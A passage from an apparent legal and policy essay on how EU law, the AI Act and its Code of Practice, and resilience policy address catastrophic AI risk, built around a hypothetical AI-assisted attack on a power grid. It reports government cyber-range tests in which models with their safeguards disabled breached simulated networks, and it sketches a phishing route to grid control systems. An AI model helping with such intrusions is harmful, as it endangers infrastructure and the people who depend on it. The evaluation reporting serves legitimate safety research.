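EU law already lets some associations go to court before anyone has suffered a loss. Under a 2020 directive on representative actions, an approved consumer body can ask a judge to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws, including the GDPR and now the AI Act. The body need not show that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless.

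Such an action can be brought before the disputed conduct begins. In May 2025, days before Meta was due to start training AI on public posts, a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused because it thought Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, but the association did not have to produce an injured user. Collective actions therefore help with the problem of who can sue, but they do not change what the law prohibits, so the association still needs a breach of one of the listed laws.

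Smuha argues that individual complaints are not enough. Besides the problem of consent, there is the risk that people may not know an AI system has wronged them, or may find the loss too small to be worth a lawsuit. Smuha therefore borrows three remedies from European environmental law.

Environmental law protects the public in three ways. The first is public oversight, including a compulsory assessment of any project likely to have serious effects. The public can read and comment on the assessment before anyone makes a decision. The second is a public body that gathers independent information, as the European Environment Agency does on the state of the environment. The third is a set of rights that everyone holds. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, people can request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, take part in decisions, and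 challenge unlawful ones in court.

Public monitoring would be the easiest of these to extend to catastrophic risk, because a monitoring agency could record near misses as well as accidents. The right to go to court is harder to extend. The neighbours of a planned power station can challenge its permit, but a developer does not normally need a permit to train a model, so there is no official decision to challenge. Smuha suggests considering similar rights against private companies, particularly those whose services have become part of the public sphere, such as social media platforms. To extend the right to models with dangerous abilities, lawmakers would first have to create an approval procedure.

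The EU has adopted part of the first idea. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that assess creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain high-risk AI systems. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and what they will do if that harm occurs. Unlike the GDPR's impact assessment, this one is required even if the system processes no personal data.

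*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026. The Commission is accepting comments until January 15, 2027, and the duty will apply from December 2, 2027. Organisations will have to report their results to a supervisory authority, which falls short of the public consultation that Smuha wanted. Article 27 also exempts AI systems used in critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. Even without that exemption, Article 27 would apply to the organisation that uses a system, not to the developer of the underlying model.

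### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a reason not to separate present harms from catastrophic ones. *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable system, with an accumulative one. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they weaken the institutions a society needs in an emergency. A shock the society could once have survived then causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

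Suppose attackers break into the grid's control system once in a hundred years on average, and one break-in in ten causes a week-long blackout. The yearly chance of a blackout is then one in a thousand, as in the invented case. If years of neglected security and falling trust in official warnings meant that one break-in in five caused a blackout, the risk would double, even though no model had become more dangerous. Rules that prevented this decline would reduce the risk as much as rules that halved the number of break-ins.

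Data-protection law could modestly reduce the risk of cyberattacks on infrastructure. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, after sending deceptive emails to the staff of electricity companies and stealing their passwords. Leaked personal data makes such emails more convincing, and the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure.

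Kasirzadeh's argument gives governments a good reason to enforce existing rights, but it can't show that enforcing them is enough. A catastrophe can happen even in a healthy society if one model gives one attacker a powerful enough new ability. The argument also depends on how strongly the smaller harms reinforce one another, which is hard to measure.

### Whether attention to catastrophe displaces other protection

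Some critics think that concern about catastrophe does damage by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

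Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the public is distracted in this way. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

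The headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential outcomes by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

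One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the many tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public opinion. They do not measure how legislators divide their time or agencies divide their budgets, which critics often worry about more.

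A recent change to the AI Act looks at first like a case of such displacement. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit, were mostly due to apply from August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which are the rules associated with catastrophe, still began on August 2, 2026, as planned.

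The dates alone do not show that one caused the other. The original Act had set the same date for model enforcement and the high-risk rules, so the EU did not bring model enforcement forward when it delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission mainly attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards for high-risk systems and to many member states' slowness in appointing authorities. The model rules depend less on either, because the Commission enforces them itself and already had a code of practice. Companies had also lobbied to reduce the Act's burden, and in July 2025 a group of large European firms asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. A critic would need evidence that officials traded one set of rules for the other, or moved staff between them, to show displacement.

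The two sets of rules also do not divide neatly into present harms and catastrophes. The postponed rules cover AI safety components in electricity networks, whose failure could cause a blackout. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside cyberattacks and loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The delay hurts people who need protection now, but its more likely causes are missing standards and pressure to cut costs.

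### Whether European law is really about rights

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the EU's main aims in regulating technology are to manage risk and keep its institutions stable, and that rights are instruments for doing so. Many scholars, most prominently Anu Bradford, instead describe EU technology law as expressing a commitment to fundamental rights, and both sides of this debate often assume the same. Mei and Sag trace the EU's priorities to Europe's long effort to prevent conflict between its states and bind their economies together. They support their argument by comparing EU and American rules on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, employment and misinformation.

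If Mei and Sag are right that European law already aims at stability, using it against catastrophic risk would be a smaller change, since it has no reason in principle to stop at harms to individuals. But supporters of the GDPR could no longer argue, as they often do, that other democracies should copy it because those countries also care about rights. Mei and Sag think the EU model would have to be justified by its results.

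Their account is more persuasive about why lawmakers adopted these rules than about what the rules now do. The GDPR's right to compensation and its restriction to personal data still bind judges, whatever its drafters intended.

### The grid attack under a broader reading of rights

The Italian ban shows that a regulator can act against a widely used AI service in ten days. That speed would be valuable after the near miss, when the same attacker might try again. But the Garante acted because of a data leak. If the near miss exposed no personal data, a data-protection authority would need an unrelated breach to justify suspending the model or ordering its deletion. Even if the authority ordered deletion, the attacker might have a copy.

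Human-rights law does better, because the near miss would count as a warning. Suppose the government learns how close the attacker came but does nothing, and two years later a second attack kills two hundred people. The families' case would resemble *Öneryıldız*, where the authorities had known about the methane and failed to act. The families would still have to show that reasonable measures could have reduced the danger. The state could answer that a foreign attacker with a foreign model was beyond its control, but it would have more trouble explaining why it had not made the grid more secure.

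The claim is much weaker before any attack. A resident with a one in 50 million chance of dying each year would almost certainly not count as a victim. An association would have to persuade the Court to extend *KlimaSeniorinnen* to AI, even though the judges in *Cannavacciuolo* refused to extend it to toxic waste.

Even a successful claim would not settle the most difficult question, which is how the state should protect people. The Court normally requires a state to provide protection and lets it choose the means. A government that lost the grid case could respond by regulating developers, making them liable for damage or paying for stronger defences. Human-rights law can therefore oblige a government to act on catastrophic risk, but another kind of law would have to supply the safeguards.

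The duty would also be missing in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not generally require the government to protect people from violence by private individuals. American families could not rely on an equivalent of *Öneryıldız* in federal court, even if their government had ignored repeated warnings.

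## The case for regulating uses and building resilience instead

A government could protect people from the grid attack without regulating AI models, by making the grid harder to break into and quicker to repair. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of this approach. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed society over decades, which gave people and institutions time to adapt.

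Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They point out that most high-risk industries already face heavy regulation whether or not a company uses AI, and think regulators are right to focus on uses. They accept some new rules, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. They mainly object to nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on publishing models for anyone to download.

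### Why the defences belong downstream

An attacker who wants to get into a grid operator's network might start by asking a model to write a friendly email to an engineer about a maintenance schedule. A colleague could make the same request. It is harmful only because of the rest of the plan, which the attacker doesn't share with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar phishing example to argue that developers will never train models to refuse misuse reliably. A model strict enough to refuse the email would be useless to honest customers, so any model lenient enough to be useful would also help the attacker, one innocent-looking step at a time.

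An AI-assisted cyberattack on an industrial control system still has to get past the operator's defences. A mail filter can catch a malicious email, and a well-designed network can prevent a stolen office password from opening the control system. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses, and against human hackers too. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

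Defenders can also use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Limits on models can take such tools away from defenders. In *The safety penalty* (2026), a post on the blog of the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco complains that increasingly restrictive models already hamper teams responding to live attacks.

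The 2026 essay also argues that restricting AI would delay its spread by only a few months. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. For a longer delay, a government would have to control downloads, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps what researchers may publish.

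### How resilience is meant to work

Narayanan and Kapoor follow the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, and liability applies afterward. Resilience combines the two kinds of approach, because the government acts in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

A simple formula shows how this differs from restricting models. The expected yearly loss from grid attacks is

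*a · s · h*,

where *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm if it does. Nonproliferation tries to reduce *a*, and resilience reduces *s* and *h*. On the earlier figures of one attempt a century and a one in ten chance of success, this is $30 million a year. Suppose that a capable model becomes widely available and there is now an attempt every ten years. The expected loss rises to $300 million. Operators could bring it back to $30 million if they cut the chance of success to one in fifty and restored power fast enough to halve the damage. But they would have to do so about as quickly as the model spread.

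Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups. One protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Another builds capacity, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. A third covers specific defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and incentives for software makers to adopt AI for security. They expect these three groups to help whatever happens with AI.

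The last group of resilience policies, which includes releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. "AI as Normal Technology" recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is difficult to follow with open models, because nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

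### The costs of restricting models

If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw will affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions would also weaken safety research, since only staff at the licensed companies would have deep access to the best models. And a society that relied on keeping a model secret would be badly prepared if someone stole it.

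They also object to basing restrictions on estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. A car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or rules, so their estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

These differences can decide whether a rule is worth having. Suppose a licensing scheme would cost $50 million a year and halve the risk of the grid attack. Leaving aside the deaths, the scheme would prevent $150 million in expected losses a year if the annual chance of an attack is one in a hundred, but only $1.5 million if it is one in ten thousand. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

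A government deciding how much to spend on resilience also has to guess at the risk, but the guess matters less because a stronger grid is useful in a winter storm too. The critique is less convincing as a reason to do nothing about models, because an unknown probability may not be low and the view that AI will favour defenders is itself an uncertain forecast.

The objections also apply much more to licences and bans than to milder rules. The 2026 essay treats a government intervention as more extraordinary if it responds to predicted harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An ordinary statute requiring developers to test their models and report the results would be precautionary, but it would impose a modest burden and have a legislature's approval. Someone could accept most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and still support such a law.

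### Where resilience may fail

Resilience works best when society can recover and learn. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and software makers then improved their products. Society might not get a second attempt after an engineered pandemic, and restoring power after the grid attack would not undo its two hundred deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that screening DNA orders is a form of prevention, but screening depends on finding a point downstream where someone can stop the attack, and on every supplier taking part.

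Defenders may also adapt too slowly. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting power plants against freezing. Many owners did not do so, and the 2021 storm was far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that power grids, hospitals and schools are under-defended and that the American government's record on resilience is poor. They blame slow policymaking, which they want to fix. They also acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI affects jobs gradually but thinks its unpredictable new abilities justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

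Some officials expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal can let an AI agent experiment on someone else's network, but a grid operator has to worry that its own agent will switch off something important.

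A single developer's decision can also change the danger for everyone downstream, including every utility. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release in August 2026 because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with stronger protections. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) had argued in April that government testing achieves little if companies have no obligation to act on the results.

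Governments can use both approaches. A Lawfare article written soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gives aviation as an example, where regulators approve each new type of aircraft and also make rules for pilots, maintenance and landing.

### The December 2026 cyber-range test

The best recent evidence about the speed of change is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026. The institute, part of the British government, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can attack without hurting anyone. Zero Energy imitates a well-secured company network and, unlike earlier ranges, has no planted way in.

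GPT-6.2 Astra broke in and completed the attack in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview had just become the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, poorly defended company network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Models went from occasional success against weak defences to consistent success against strong ones in about seven months. A utility would struggle to replace its control equipment in that time.

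The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks whose staff look for intruders and shut them out, because an attacker there would have to go unnoticed for fifteen hours.

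Zero Energy was not a power grid either. An updated Mythos Preview completed the institute's industrial-control range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But real systems can be harder. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none in the top tier.

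The NCSC responded by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Supporters of rules on AI models can argue that if the public version is less dangerous than the one the institute tested, it is because OpenAI added protections that laws about power grids did not require.

### The grid attack under existing law

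Even without any law specific to AI, most of those involved in the grid attack would have legal duties.

| Who | United States | European Union | After the near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Must not damage computers without authorisation; faces up to life in prison for knowingly or recklessly causing death (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Must not interfere with information systems; faces a maximum sentence of at least five years if the target is critical infrastructure | The attempt is also a crime |
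| Grid operator | Must meet national cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid | Must manage cyber risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours (NIS2 directive) | US: must report attempts on covered systems by the end of the next day. EU: must report an intrusion that could have caused severe disruption, and may report one it kept out |
| Maker of the control software | Owes security mainly through its contracts with operators | Must report flaws that attackers are exploiting and, from December 2027, meet security standards (Cyber Resilience Act) | The EU reporting duty applies if the attacker used a flaw in the product |
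| Government | Can order emergency measures to protect the grid | Must maintain national incident-response teams | The US power also covers an imminent attack |
| Model developer | Must not intentionally help the attacker | Must not intentionally help the attacker | No duty to report |

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI does not operate in a legal vacuum. The operator's duties are the most useful because they apply before anyone is hurt and do not depend on which model the attacker uses. But they have gaps, and the American standards, for example, leave out the local distribution lines that carry power to homes, which are mostly a matter for the states.

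Criminal law is weak against foreign governments. *December pattern in Eastern European cyber effect operations* (j91321, 2026) attributes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector to hackers linked to the Russian state, who are unlikely to be tried in Poland.

The more serious gap is that none of these laws requires the developer to look for signs of an attack, or to warn the grid company after a near miss. If the attacker uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to detect the attack and close the account before anyone at the grid company notices. A duty to report would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of resilience measures and would not restrict anyone's access to AI.

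### Evidence that would move each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be hard to defend if attackers using AI regularly defeated organisations with good security and alert staff, but that has not happened so far. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This suggests that ordinary precautions still work where people take them. The agency does not expect the current situation to last, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

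They should also reconsider if open models fall years behind the best closed ones, because restrictions would then give defenders enough time to prepare. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability.

Supporters of model rules should change their minds if defenders with equally good AI keep winning. The institute could test this by running Zero Energy again with a security team that also has Astra. If downloadable models stay as far behind as they were in 2025, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra will be available to anyone between March and July 2027, without safeguards its developer can enforce. That could provide a less controlled test. If power companies then went several years without a serious AI-assisted blackout, the case for restricting models to protect the grid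 would be much weaker.

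## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to look for dangers like the grid attack and reduce them, even if nobody has come to harm. The Act calls such a company, usually the model's developer, a provider. Its duties come from placing a model on the EU market, so a Californian company with European customers has them too. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026.

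### Which models the rules cover

Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through products other companies build on the model.

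Because foreseeable harm is enough, a danger that has never hurt anyone can qualify as a systemic risk. Under the GDPR, by contrast, nobody can claim compensation for a purely hypothetical risk. The Act also treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A provider would therefore have to consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of 200 deaths, rather than each resident's 1 in 50 million chance of death.

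The first condition is harder to apply, because it compares each model with the best ones available. If a model a year behind the leaders could already help with the grid attack, the danger would be just as great but no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with these rules, have asked the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. They wrote the Code assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

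Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model can enter the category in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, though experts dispute the value of this proxy. Or the European Commission can decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the model's size, the quality of its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. The Commission's answers to common questions add that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A fairly small model that was unusually good at operating industrial software could therefore qualify.

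Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters because companies reserve computing power long before they use it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that a provider may know a model will cross the threshold well before training ends, so the Commission can learn of a model before it exists. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to prove this. If it fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

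### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties under Article 53. The European Commission summarises them as keeping documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopting a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training content. These duties would do little to prevent catastrophic harm, such as an attack on a power grid.

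The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something harmful. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. And they must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers, since the developer can't monitor how a stolen copy is used.

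Except for incident reporting, these duties apply whether or not anyone has been injured. The risk assessment also covers everyone the model might endanger, not only its users or the people in its training data. Leaving out those other people was the main gap in the GDPR's impact assessment.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2, 2027, to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the rules.

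### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 is about a page long and does not explain how to test a model or how much risk is too much. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that follows it can cite this as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it complies with the Act. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

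A signatory begins by writing a framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and describe the safeguards it will need by then. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The company must also fully assess each model before release.

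A signatory starts the assessment by identifying risks, four of which are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure, so the signatory must include the grid attack even though it has never happened and older models might also be capable of it. The signatory must also consider other possible risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions major accidents and threats to critical sectors. For each risk it identifies, the signatory develops scenarios, such as a criminal using the model to get from a utility's office network into its control system.

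The company then analyses each risk by gathering evidence from past incidents, research and forecasts, testing the model, and working out how the harm might come about and how likely and severe it would be. It must keep monitoring the model after release. It must also consider, as far as it can foresee them, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. This last requirement addresses much of the complaint that a rule about models overlooks what makes a model dangerous in practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the required attention to specific types of risk as an advance on what companies were already doing.

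The company then compares the results with acceptance criteria it has set itself, normally tiers based on what a model can do. A first tier for cyber offence might be the ability to take over a poorly defended network, and a second the ability to take over a well-secured one. On that scale, the leading models moved up a tier in the British government's tests between April and December 2026. The Code requires companies to justify their tiers and leave a safety margin, but it does not set a maximum probability of disaster, so the company initially decides whether a one in a thousand chance of the grid attack is acceptable.

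If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to reduce it and assess the model again before going ahead. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access to trusted users first. It could also watch accounts for suspicious patterns. That would help with Narayanan and Kapoor's problem of the friendly email to an engineer, because a request that looks innocent alone may look suspicious after a week of questions about the same utility. Other measures protect the model from theft, including theft by the company's own staff.

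Finally, the company reports to the AI Office on how it assessed the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also decide who inside the company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes between those who oversee a risk, those who own it, those who help manage and monitor it, and those who provide assurance that the system works. The Code requires the company to give them enough money, staff and computing power.

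### When a company must report an incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most of these harms are familiar from accident law. The Code applies this list to models, adds cybersecurity breaches and sets a reporting deadline for each kind of event.

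| What the model helped to cause | First report due within | The grid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Uncertain, because the power comes back after a week |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | Applies; may also cover the near miss if the attacker got into the network |
| Death | 10 days | Applies |
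| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | Applies |

Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and give customers a clear way to report them. These duties help after an attack by an unknown person, when a company might otherwise not learn of its own role for months.

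The reporting duty keeps much of the logic of individual-harm law. A company would have to report a single death linked to its model within ten days. But if its researchers discovered that the model could shut down a dozen power grids, and nobody had used it to try, there would be no serious incident to report. The company would have to address the discovery in its risk assessment instead, which might take longer to reach the AI Office.

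The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention near misses, and the Code sets no separate deadline for reporting them. The Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks, and to review their framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. This also applies to near misses involving other companies' similar models. The Code also calls for companies to keep records before an incident occurs, because the evidence that explains it is often scattered or overwritten by the time they notice it.

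### The Commission's powers

The AI Office can begin by requesting documents or information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a company to add safeguards, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can also make a company's promises legally binding.

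Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter is about appointing a representative in the EU) but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can require safeguards against such a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. It can request a restriction or recall without an evaluation if this is "necessary and appropriate". After a near miss, a restriction or recall could therefore be the fastest measure available, even though it is the most drastic.

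A company that breaks the rules, ignores a request or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 requires the Commission to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

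The Commission can fine a developer for the breach itself, so the fine does not have to match the size of a catastrophe to deter one. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion skips the tests that might have revealed the danger to the grid. The largest possible fine is $600 million, a fiftieth of the $30 billion loss. But if the Commission imposed that fine for one such breach in ten, skipping the tests would cost the developer $60 million on average, twice the attack's expected annual damage of $30 million. If the Commission fined only 1.3 percent of breaches, the share of GDPR cases that ended in a fine, that average would fall to $7.8 million. The deterrent therefore depends more on how often the AI Office catches breaches than on the maximum fine in Article 101.

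The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

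The Commission had asked companies about particular incidents by early December, but it does not appear to have taken any further formal step, such as an evaluation, a restriction or a fine. After only four months, this is weak evidence of reluctance. Christoph points out that under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The Commission's guidance on its enforcement powers also describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, with formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

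### The case for regulating at the model

The best argument for this regime is that the developer can act earlier than anyone else. It can test a model before release, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, it can see suspicious behaviour that a utility would miss. A single safeguard put in place by the developer can protect every grid operator in Europe, including those that have neglected their own defences. The ordinary laws that would apply to the grid attack do not require the developer to look for an attack. The AI Act adds that duty without limiting what honest customers may do.

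The Code also avoids the weakness Shavell found in regulation, which is applying a single standard to companies that are not equally dangerous. It lets each company propose tiers and safeguards to suit its own models, and requires the company to defend them to the AI Office. This uses the companies' superior knowledge and leaves room for testing methods to improve, whereas a detailed technical standard written in 2025 might already be out of date.

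*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may shape what the rest of the world expects of developers. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, and that it had been discussing their safety practices with them for a year before it could compel anyone to comply.

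None of this proves that the rules have made a catastrophe less likely. Most of the companies that signed the Code had published safety policies before it existed, so they would have done some of the work they now report to the EU anyway, though they can no longer quietly abandon it.

### Companies that judge themselves

A company that wants to release a model has to decide how dangerous the model is and whether the danger is acceptable, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it is. Kaminski raised the same concern about AI risk regulation in general. The AI Office does not have to approve a model before release, whereas an aviation authority has to approve a new aircraft, so a model could reach the public on the basis of a mistaken or dishonest assessment that no official has checked.

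The law itself gives companies considerable discretion. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns the uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. A company could use that flexibility to define its tiers so that its next model always falls just below the tier that would require expensive safeguards. The Commission could reply that nobody knows enough to write an exact definition, and that a rigid one would be easier to evade.

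Supporters of the regime can also point to several checks. The company must give its reasons in writing and can be fined for lying to the Commission. The Code, unlike the Act, requires outside testing, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. Employees can report problems through the AI Office's confidential whistleblower channel, and the Office can then test the model itself.

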